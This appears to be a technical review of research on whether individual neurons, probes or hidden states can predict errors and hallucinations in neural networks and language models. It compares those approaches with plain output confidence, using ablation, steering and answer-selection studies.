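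The strongest candidate is neuron 4146 in layer 16, which appeared in the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections in Gemma and in the BioASQ selection in MedGemma. Neuron 3593 in layer 26 appeared in Gemma's TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections and MedGemma's BioASQ selection, while neuron 5754 in layer 29 appeared only in the comparison between models. The comparisons between question sets used a repeat of the TriviaQA search in Gemma, while the comparison between models seems to have used the original run. Because both runs used the same model and question set, the comparisons are only partly independent. Gemma and MedGemma are closely related, so the same number can identify corresponding neurons in both, but there is no reason to expect neuron 4146 in a Llama model to behave similarly.

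Cavus and colleagues point out that each of these candidate neurons may just represent a cluster of correlated neurons, and they don't claim that the candidates uniquely encode hallucination. They propose testing the candidates further, for example by switching them off one at a time. They also don't report how well neuron 4146 separates right from wrong answers by itself, so it can't yet be used as a reliability indicator.

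### Why transfer worked for biomedicine but not for law

Gao and colleagues found that the trivia probe was right about 71% of the time on BioASQ, averaged over six models. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, the general-knowledge probe had an average AUROC of 0.589 on the other five domains. The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the difference in results.

The use of different measures doesn't explain the gap between the studies' results. If a probe's scores follow two normal distributions with the same spread, 71% accuracy at the best threshold corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, still far above 0.589. The same conversion turns Gao and colleagues' average accuracy of 79% on TriviaQA into an AUROC of about 0.87, close to Vaddi and Vaddi's 0.861 for general knowledge. The results are therefore similar for trivia and differ only when the kind of question changes.

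Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two studies either, since both tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Gao and colleagues' results, the three smaller models averaged 71% on BioASQ and the three larger ones 72%. Among Vaddi and Vaddi's models, the drop was smallest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.160, but largest in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini, at 0.294. Models much larger than 8 billion parameters might behave differently on law or finance, but nobody has published a test of this.

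Differences in labelling probably account for part of the gap. Gao and colleagues trained on answers that were consistently right or wrong, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi labelled each answer individually. When a question has only a few options, lucky guesses also count as correct. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when a model guesses, and the model guesses on half of the questions and gets the rest right. If every guess is wrong, as nearly all would be with free-text answers, the neuron's AUROC is 1. With two options, half of the guesses are right and the AUROC falls to 0.83. This drop is far too small to explain the general-knowledge probe's average of 0.634 on moral questions.

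Both studies also tested the whole probe on the new questions with its original weights, so refitting can't explain the difference. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different domains involve different groups of neurons, but they don't report how much the selections for different domains overlap. Because they kept the weights fixed, their probes could also have failed if the same neurons stayed informative and only the weights needed to change. For example, one code probe had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, and reversing its sign would give 0.790. The missing experiment is to keep the trivia neurons, fit new weights on law or finance questions, and compare the result with random neurons. Even if that worked, a user would need labelled answers from the new domain to fit the weights.

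I think the most likely explanation is the type of question. BioASQ changes the subject but still asks for a fact in free text, as TriviaQA does. Every transfer from Vaddi and Vaddi's general-knowledge set changes the subject, the task and the form of the answer. Their probes transferred best between law and science, the two multiple-choice sets. They attribute this to the structured reasoning both subjects require, but their data can't separate that from the effect of the shared format. A shared format isn't enough by itself, because moral reasoning and code both have two possible answers and transfer poorly, though the code probes were too weak for this to be strong evidence. Asking a model the same trivia questions in free-text and multiple-choice form would show how much the format matters.

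Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports only the claim that Gao and colleagues' probe transfers between sets of short factual questions. This is narrower than the "strong generalization across diverse scenarios" described in their abstract. All three studies are recent preprints, and Cavus and colleagues' replication covers only two closely related models.

### Truth neurons

Neurons involved in getting answers right might transfer better than neurons that predict errors. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched for them in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false answer to choose from. For each neuron, they estimated how much its activity raised the probability of the true answer compared with the false one. They kept neurons that consistently raised the true answer's relative probability,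 using half of the data to select them and the other half for the statistical tests.

They then set the selected neurons' activations to zero. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in every model, by 1.4 to 18.8 percentage points, while zeroing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. To see whether the effect extended to other questions, they repeated the test on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

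| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | −7.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | −5.7 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | −18.8 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | −8.0 | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | −12.5 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 new tests, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. But in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing 655 neurons hardly changed accuracy on TruthfulQA and cut it from 51% to 28% on MMLU, which looks more like general damage than a loss of truthfulness. A comparison with random neurons on the new datasets would help distinguish these two explanations, but the published results include one only for TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues also turned TriviaQA into a choice between two answers, so the format stayed the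 same in this transfer.

The experiment doesn't show that these neurons could be used to warn of wrong answers. The search used only questions that the model answered correctly, so it never compared the neurons' activity on right and wrong answers. A neuron that helps a model choose between options could be equally active when the model chooses the wrong one. Li and colleagues leave lie detection with these neurons to future research.

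### Learned features instead of neurons

Polysemantic neurons might transfer poorly because each one mixes several things, and the mixture changes with the subject. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these things. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *HalluSAE* (2026) used 100 of about 131,000 such features to detect hallucinations, and reports that they are more robust to changes of domain than statistics based on raw activations.

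*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported less encouraging results on three tasks where probes using sparse autoencoder features did badly on new kinds of data. Removing the features that seemed irrelevant to the task helped, but the improvement was much smaller than the original drop. Features that seemed relevant had therefore also stopped working, and obvious shortcuts were not the probes' main problem.

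*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers one explanation. In its simplified example, the training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. When there are more concepts than neurons, so that concepts must share neurons, both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on the new combination, even though each concept appeared in training. A probe trained on trivia might have a similar problem with legal language in a multiple-choice question.

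The most relevant test for language models is Heindrich, Torr and colleagues' *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025). They looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, for example whether a passage contains the information the question asks for. Answerability is not the same as correctness, but a model that answers an unanswerable question is usually making something up.

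On the passages used for the search, the best single features were about 80% accurate, and linear probes on the layer's full activations were about 90% accurate. Both were unpredictable on other datasets. Both did well on equations with missing values. On questions about celebrities, some of which named people who weren't famous, a few of the features worked but the linear probe did badly. The features failed on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original passages but didn't beat the best single feature on other datasets.

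Heindrich and colleagues also found good features for the yes-or-no, equation and celebrity questions in an earlier layer. They had missed these features when searching on the original passages, and needed labelled examples from the new datasets to find them.

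## Whether the network depends on the neurons that predict its behaviour

Switching off Li and colleagues' truth neurons changes a model's answers, but nobody has shown that the activity of these neurons indicates when an answer is wrong. The activity of other neurons does correlate with errors, but the network may make little or no use of it.

A neuron that accompanies errors without causing them could become a poor indicator of them when the data change. Similarly, fever helps a doctor recognise an infection without causing it, but it is a poor guide when every patient takes a drug to lower it.

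### Why causation might matter

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they build models to predict disease. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two strategies for choosing predictors that still work in other hospitals. One is to keep variables with a direct causal link to the disease, including its consequences, and the other is to keep only its causes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), a method for training networks, likewise treats causes as stable across datasets and consequences as specific to one dataset.

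Suppose a classifier tends to label any animal in snow a husky. Neuron S detects snow and raises the "husky" score. Neuron T detects the date stamp that one camera prints on its photographs, and has no effect on the output. If that camera took all the snowy photographs in the search set and no others, S and T will be active on the same mislabelled wolves and have the same AUROC. On photographs from other cameras, T will be inactive even when the classifier mislabels wolves. Ablating each neuron would have revealed the difference, because removing S lowers the "husky" score on snowy photographs and removing T does not change the output.

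But the test wouldn't guarantee that S will keep predicting mistakes, because whether the output is correct depends on the photographs as well as the network's weights. The next user might photograph a sledging centre, where every animal in the snow is a husky and the few mistakes happen indoors. S would still raise the "husky" score, but that label would now be correct, so S's AUROC for predicting mistakes would fall below 0.5.

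A neuron the network doesn't use can also predict errors reliably. If blur makes photographs hard to classify, a neuron that detects blur may predict errors on many datasets, even if removing it doesn't change the network's output.

### Removing neurons that respond to one class

Researchers have tested the link between what a neuron responds to and what the network needs mostly with class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

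selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest),

where *μ*max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and *μ*rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. A neuron that is active only on cats has a selectivity of 1.

One study set neurons to zero one at a time in three image classifiers and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small MNIST network, a neuron's selectivity had almost no correlation with the rise in loss (0.095). In an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important than others.

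Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same layout on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood losing neurons better than the five that did worst. Accurate networks may therefore depend less on any one neuron, which would make a single neuron's role harder to detect by removing it.

However, the drop in overall accuracy can understate how much a network depends on a neuron. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. The largest of 365 changes will partly reflect luck, but with 200 test photographs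 per class, luck can't plausibly explain drops this big.

Ablating more selective neurons tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, so both studies can be right. An error-correlated neuron could likewise matter for only some inputs, so an ablation test should examine the kinds of input on which the neuron predicts errors, as well as overall accuracy.

### Training networks without selective neurons

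Ablation tests a network that has already learned to use its neurons. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead asked whether networks need to learn selective neurons. They added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded average selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy much more, to about 25% at the strongest setting described for ResNet18.

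The networks might have kept the same information in combinations of neurons, where the penalty wouldn't affect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums of activations, and found that the penalty had made those less selective too.

In a blog post about this research, Meta AI (2020) asked whether selectivity is part of a network's engine or its exhaust, which is related to a car's speed but doesn't propel it. The experiments show that a network can do without highly selective neurons if it learns to from the start. The bedroom and waterfall results make clear that this doesn't mean an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons.

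### Neurons that probes can read

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compared probing and ablation directly in four ImageNet classifiers, using 50 classes for AlexNet and 8 each for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

For each class and layer, they sorted the neurons by how much more active each was on that class than on others, and divided them into four equal groups. They then divided each group into four by average activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of labels.

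Probes did best with the most selective neurons, whether these were much more or much less active on the class. Ablation did the most damage when it removed neurons that were both selective for the class and highly active in general. Removing that group from one AlexNet layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. Removing the neurons that were less active on a class hardly affected the network's ability to recognise it. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the neurons probes identify are only weakly related to those ablation identifies.

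Part of the mismatch may come from removing neurons by setting them to zero, which can't change the output on images where their activation is already zero. If a neuron is active on everything except bookcases, a probe can recognise a bookcase from the neuron's zero activation, and the network may do the same, but ablating the neuron on photographs of bookcases won't reveal this. A fairer test would also activate the neuron on those photographs and check whether the network stops predicting "bookcase".

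These image studies show that a neuron can carry a clear signal that the network barely depends on, so researchers can't assume that a neuron correlated with errors contributes to them. None of the studies selected neurons for their relationship to errors, and they don't estimate how often error-correlated neurons contribute to errors. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) reports a similar difference between the linguistic information that neurons encode and the information a model uses.

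### Steering medical answers

Vankadaru and colleagues' medical study does concern errors. They tested three medical language models and one general model, each on about 21,000 questions. The questions came from MedMCQA and MedQA, which contain exam questions, and from expert-labelled and automatically generated versions of PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The probes read activations from one layer as the model began to answer.

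| Model | Answers wrong | AUROC, all questions | AUROC from knowing only the dataset | AUROC within MedMCQA | AUROC within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 45% | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Meditron-7B | 56% | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57% | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.553 | 0.563 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.851 | 0.779 |

The overall scores are good, but they pool datasets of very different difficulty. Meditron got 74% of MedQA questions wrong and only 5% of the generated PubMedQA questions. The fourth column, calculated from these error rates, gives the AUROC of a detector that uses only the question's source dataset. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, such a detector would do almost as well as the probe. The last two columns come from a separate analysis by Vankadaru and colleagues, with slightly lower overall scores. They also show that those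 two models' probes were only a little better than guessing within either exam. Llama's probe worked well within both.

The researchers then changed activations on the 20% of questions they had held out. They tried shifting selected neurons, shifting activations along the main direction in which they varied, and shifting them along the difference between average activations on wrong and right answers. As controls, they shifted random neurons and activations along unrelated directions.

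Changing the selected neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference may be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger shifts didn't make correct answers reliably more or less likely. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls.

Some of these tests were unlikely to show an effect. Llama made only 89 mistakes on the generated PubMedQA questions, which leaves about 18 in the held-out fifth. In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the selected neurons may have been ones that distinguish the datasets, and there is no obvious reason why changing those would correct an answer. The most informative failure is therefore the intervention on Llama for the two exams, where the probe detected errors and the held-out questions included hundreds of them. But the researchers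 intervened at only one layer, so the result doesn't rule out that the model uses the signal at other layers.

### Readable, used and correctable

A network may depend on a signal even if nobody can use that signal to correct its answers, so a failed correction is weaker evidence against dependence than it seems. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 questions, and none made a real difference. But erasing a direction associated with these mistakes lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing ten random directions changed it by only +0.3 points. The model's answers apparently depended on something along that direction.

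Liu's probe for correctness could still help decide when to withhold an answer, since that use doesn't depend on successful steering. However, the probe's AUROC was only 0.610 on separate test questions.

In other cases the errors can be corrected, but not through the neurons that best predict them. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models that call a tool, such as a search engine, when they don't need one, or fail to call one when they do. The sparsest detectors predicted these mistakes well from between 1 and 16 neurons. Changing the neurons that a detector relied on had no more effect than the controls did. But the researchers also built steering directions from thousands of neurons across many layers, and applied them only when the detector predicted a mistake. Averaged over six models, this reduced the rate of unnecessary calls from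 13.1% to 2.6% and raised the share of correct calls when a tool was needed from 68.9% to 83.1%.

Steering changed far more of the network than changing the probe's neurons did, so those few neurons may still play a part. The comparison does show that these mistakes can be corrected from inside the model.

Steering guided by a probe sometimes works too. Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that it repairs some of a model's errors, and that its benefit grew during training in two sizes of the Pythia language model. Steering can work even when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports directions that could make most of the tested models name an object's colour, although no decoder the researchers tried could read the task from the activations. Gao and colleagues' scaling experiments changed how compliant models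 were, which is different from correcting their factual errors.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can make an important neuron look unimportant if other parts of the network compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect after removing single components of attention layers, but the compensation was partial and varied a lot.

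Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose neuron A adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and neuron B responds to A by subtracting 1.5. Removing A takes away its 4 points but also B's subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.5. B seems to have compensated for the loss of A, although the way it responds to A never changed. Of 81 neurons and other directions they tested in four language models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change upstream, and 52 of those opposed it.

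The same experiments, in which models judged statements true or false, show that a single neuron can strongly affect a model's output. In Llama-3-8B, giving one neuron the activation it had on the opposite statement cut the model's margin between "true" and "false" by 53%. Ahmad and colleagues used only statements that the models judged correctly, so we can't infer from this neuron's effect whether it predicts mistakes.

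Setting a neuron to zero may also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Ahmad and colleagues measure this by comparing a true statement with a matching false one. In slightly rearranged form, their measure is

dose = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*),

where *a* is the neuron's normal activation, *m* is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and *v* is the value the researcher sets. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

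If the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of (0 − 3) / (5 − 3), or −1.5. This pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement would, so it does more than remove the evidence that the statement is true. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4, setting the activation to that average gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron in these different ways could therefore reach different conclusions about its importance.

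Morcos and colleagues found that, in CIFAR-10 networks, setting neurons to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because many ReLU neurons are often at zero anyway.

Correlated neurons cause a further problem because one may be enough to keep the prediction correct when another is removed. Suppose the correct label leads by 3 points and two neurons each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the label doesn't change, but removing both makes the network wrong. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a pair of neurons often did more damage than the two separate removals added together. H-neurons belong to clusters of correlated neurons, so removing one of them would be a weak test. Researchers would need to remove the whole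 cluster and check whether this does more damage than removing equally active neurons that don't predict errors.

### What a causal test adds to a predictive one

A causal test is most useful for choosing between neurons that predict errors equally well on the available data, like the snow and date-stamp neurons. If changing a neuron causes the mistakes it predicts, there is some reason to expect it to keep predicting them with a different camera. If changing it has no effect, researchers should look harder for a confounder, but they needn't discard the neuron. In both cases, they need labelled examples from new settings to check whether the neuron still predicts errors there.

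To test whether causal neurons are more stable, researchers could pair a neuron that affects the errors with one that doesn't but has the same AUROC on one dataset. They would choose the pairs within classes or question types to control for difficulty, then fix the thresholds and compare how much each neuron's AUROC falls on several new datasets. The comparison would need many pairs, because chance alone typically shifts an AUROC by about 0.02 on a dataset with 200 errors and 1,800 correct predictions. None of the studies described here has made this comparison.

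A second experiment would change the inputs instead of the neuron. Researchers could edit the snow out of photographs of wolves that the classifier mislabels, and add snow to photographs of wolves that it labels correctly. If the neuron's activation and the classifier's mistakes both disappear when snow is removed and appear when it is added, snow causes both. The neuron's activation should then keep predicting mistakes wherever snow still misleads the classifier, which users could check with a small labelled sample of their own snowy photographs.

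## What neuron activity adds to the network's own confidence

Whether or not a neuron causes errors, it is a useful indicator only if it helps predict them better than the network's output confidence does alone. Confidence can be computed without labelled errors, so it avoids a risk of searching thousands of neurons, which is that the chosen neuron may match the labelled errors only by chance.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel ranked predictions by softmax probability alone. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It was 0.82 for a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. Gorbett and Blanchard's detector used the activity of a whole layer, but improved on confidence by only about 0.01 for natural errors in CIFAR-10.

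### Methods that claim to beat confidence

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence with alternative measures using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged as a system accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. A lower AURC is better. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, and only the third most confident is wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three and four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.146.

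Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, which matters because some methods change the classifier. One competing method, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. It had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than confidence averaged over 50 runs with random neurons switched off. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a better AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets.

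Plain confidence did best overall, but other methods beat it on some tests. ConfidNet had a better (lower) AURC than confidence on medical images (0.005 against 0.010) but a worse one on photographs from wildlife cameras (0.143 against 0.062). A method based on distance from the training images' activations did better than confidence when a digit classifier was given digits missing from its training (0.124 against 0.147), but much worse on the wildlife photographs (0.188 against 0.086). As with the rare pairs of neurons, the activations were more useful for detecting new classes than for detecting ordinary mistakes.

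*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform confidence scores taken from the network's output. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that most detectors that read an image classifier's activations measure how clearly the image belongs to one class rather than another, which softmax confidence already reflects. These detectors added little when they combined them with confidence.

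Confidence is a single number computed from many activations, so the activations can change in ways that barely affect it. One signal based on such changes did add information to confidence. It takes the part of the activations that lies outside their usual pattern of variation and measures how typical that part is for the predicted class. The gain was larger where confidence was worse at ranking wrong predictions below correct ones, so a developer can forecast the gain by checking how well confidence ranks them on ordinary validation images.

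### Neurons that set the confidence

A few neurons in language models affect output confidence while barely changing which token ranks first. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The first such neuron stood out because it had large weights but almost no direct effect on the differences between token scores. Training penalises large weights, so the fact that the neuron kept them suggested that it mattered.

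Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such neurons act:

1. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small.
2. An entropy neuron in the last layer adds a large amount to this list, but almost entirely in directions that the calculation of token scores ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen of these directions.
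3. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the list by its spread. The neuron has made the spread larger, so everything else in the list shrinks.
4. The token scores move closer together in the same order, and softmax turns them into more even probabilities.

Suppose the list has three numbers, (3, 4, 0), and the model divides it by its length, which is 5, to get (0.6, 0.8, 0). (Real models use a slightly different measure of spread.) If the score for "dog" is ten times the first number and the score for "cat" is ten times the second, the scores are 6 and 8, and the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Suppose an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third number, which neither score uses, before the division. The length rises to 13, the scores fall to 2.31 and 3.08, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.68, though "cat" still ranks first.

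Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by ablation, setting a neuron's activation to its average and measuring how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation while holding the division in step 3 constant, which left only the neuron's direct effect on the scores. Holding the division constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The division accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

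One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, lowers the model's confidence in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%. On phrases that recurred naturally, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

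### Whether such a neuron reveals more than the confidence

A model's confidence depends both on its entropy neurons and on how far apart the token scores were before the division, so two predictions can both have a confidence of 0.68 for different reasons. In one, "cat" was well ahead and an entropy neuron reduced its lead, as in the example. In the other, the lead was small from the start and the neuron was inactive. The neuron's activation distinguishes these cases, which the confidence alone cannot do.

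The distinction helps a user only if the neuron adjusts confidence by the wrong amount. If the adjustment is exactly right, both kinds of prediction will be wrong 32% of the time. If it is too small, predictions with an active neuron will be wrong more often than that, and the neuron's activity will be a useful warning. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test whether the adjustment is the right size. They studied next-token prediction in ordinary text and left question answering to future research.

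Neuron 2378 also shows that high activity in an entropy neuron isn't in itself a sign of error. The neuron became more active during the second copy of the text, where the model's predictions were much better, so a user who treated it as one would have wrongly distrusted these better predictions. Its activity also wouldn't give an early warning, since the neuron is in the last layer and acts just before the model computes its probabilities.

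The evidence that models use these neurons to express uncertainty is also incomplete. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports cases in which raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, and cautions that setting a neuron's activation to fixed values doesn't show how the model normally uses it.

### Counting active neurons

In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the number of neurons a model uses indicates whether its answer is correct. They had Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained to reason step by step, write 64 answers to each problem in AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition. For each token, they counted a neuron as active if it was among the roughly 500 that contributed most to the token's score. They then collected all the neurons that were active for at least one token in the answer.

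Chen and colleagues found that the network activated fewer different neurons when its answer was correct than when it was wrong. The network can activate more neurons over a longer answer, but the difference remained when the researchers compared answers after the same number of tokens. The number of neurons activated also rose with entropy and fell as self-certainty, a confidence measure based on token probabilities, increased. A low number may therefore partly be another sign of a confident answer.

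To see whether the active neurons contain information that average entropy doesn't, Chen and colleagues plotted the answers so that those with similar sets of active neurons appeared close together. Answers in the same cluster often had different entropies. This shows that the sets contain extra information, but not that this information predicts which answers are right.

They also used the neurons to choose one of the 64 answers. One method uses the Jaccard index to measure how much each answer's active neurons overlap with those of the other answers, and picks the answer that overlaps most with its closest neighbours. Another picks the answer with the fewest active neurons. The table compares the percentage of questions each method got right with the average for a single answer and with a majority vote. The maths questions come from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, and the science questions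 from GPQA, a graduate-level set.

| Model and questions | Average answer | Majority vote | Neuron overlap | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think, maths | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think, science | 66.3 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, maths | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, science | 58.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths | 51.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
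| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, science | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Because all 64 answers are to the same question, the methods can't succeed just by recognising difficult questions. Both methods did better than an average answer in every row. But neuron overlap beat majority voting only once, by about one question, and did much worse on one set of maths problems. The results don't include a method that chooses answers by entropy or self-certainty, so they don't show an improvement over confidence.

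Overlap would be most useful for computer code, because correct programs can differ too much for a vote to work. Chen and colleagues write that their approach consistently beats the average answer on code, but choosing by overlap did so in only five of nine comparisons. Choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons also helped less on code than on maths, and sometimes choosing the one with the most worked better.

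In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose among 64 answers after only 32 tokens of each and let the model finish only the chosen one. They report that this saved up to 99% of the tokens, but writing a single answer instead of 64 would save about 98% without looking at any neurons. Compared with an average answer, which is a fairer baseline, choosing the opening with the fewest active neurons improved accuracy on maths by 5 to 10 percentage points, or three to six problems out of 60. Neuron activity in the first 32 tokens may therefore be a useful signal, though the test was small.

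### CLUE: comparing a new answer with past successes and failures

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states, the running lists of numbers passed between layers, instead of individual neurons. It subtracts each layer's hidden state at the start of the model's reasoning from that layer's hidden state at the end. It averages this change over 10,000 correct answers and separately over 10,000 wrong ones, then labels a new answer correct if its change is closer to the average for correct answers.

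For example, suppose the average change is (2, 0) for correct answers and (0, 2) for wrong ones. A new answer with a change of (1.5, 1) is 1.12 away from the first average and 1.80 from the second, so CLUE labels it correct.

On AIME24, CLUE correctly labelled 80.9% of Nemotron-1.5B's answers as right or wrong. The model got 45% of its answers right, so labelling every answer as wrong would have scored 55%. CLUE's 81.1% for Polaris-4B is less impressive, because labelling every answer as right would have scored 79.2%. Both figures pool answers to different problems, so CLUE may partly have detected which problems were hard.

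Liang and colleagues then ranked 64 answers to each question by their distance from the average for correct answers, and took a majority vote among the closest 16. This is a better test because it compares answers to the same question and includes DeepConf, a competing method based on confidence. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right.

| Model and questions | Majority vote of 64 | DeepConf | CLUE |
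|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME24 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME25 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 44.4 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME24 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME25 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 56.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME24 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.6 |

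CLUE beat DeepConf in six rows and tied in three. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem. The gains were largest for Nemotron-1.5B, the smallest model, where confidence did no better than voting. For DeepSeek-8B, CLUE's total advantage was about one more science question answered correctly. This pattern resembles Shin and Kim's finding that activations add most where confidence works badly. CLUE also learned from 20,000 graded answers, and training a confidence score on them might have improved it too.

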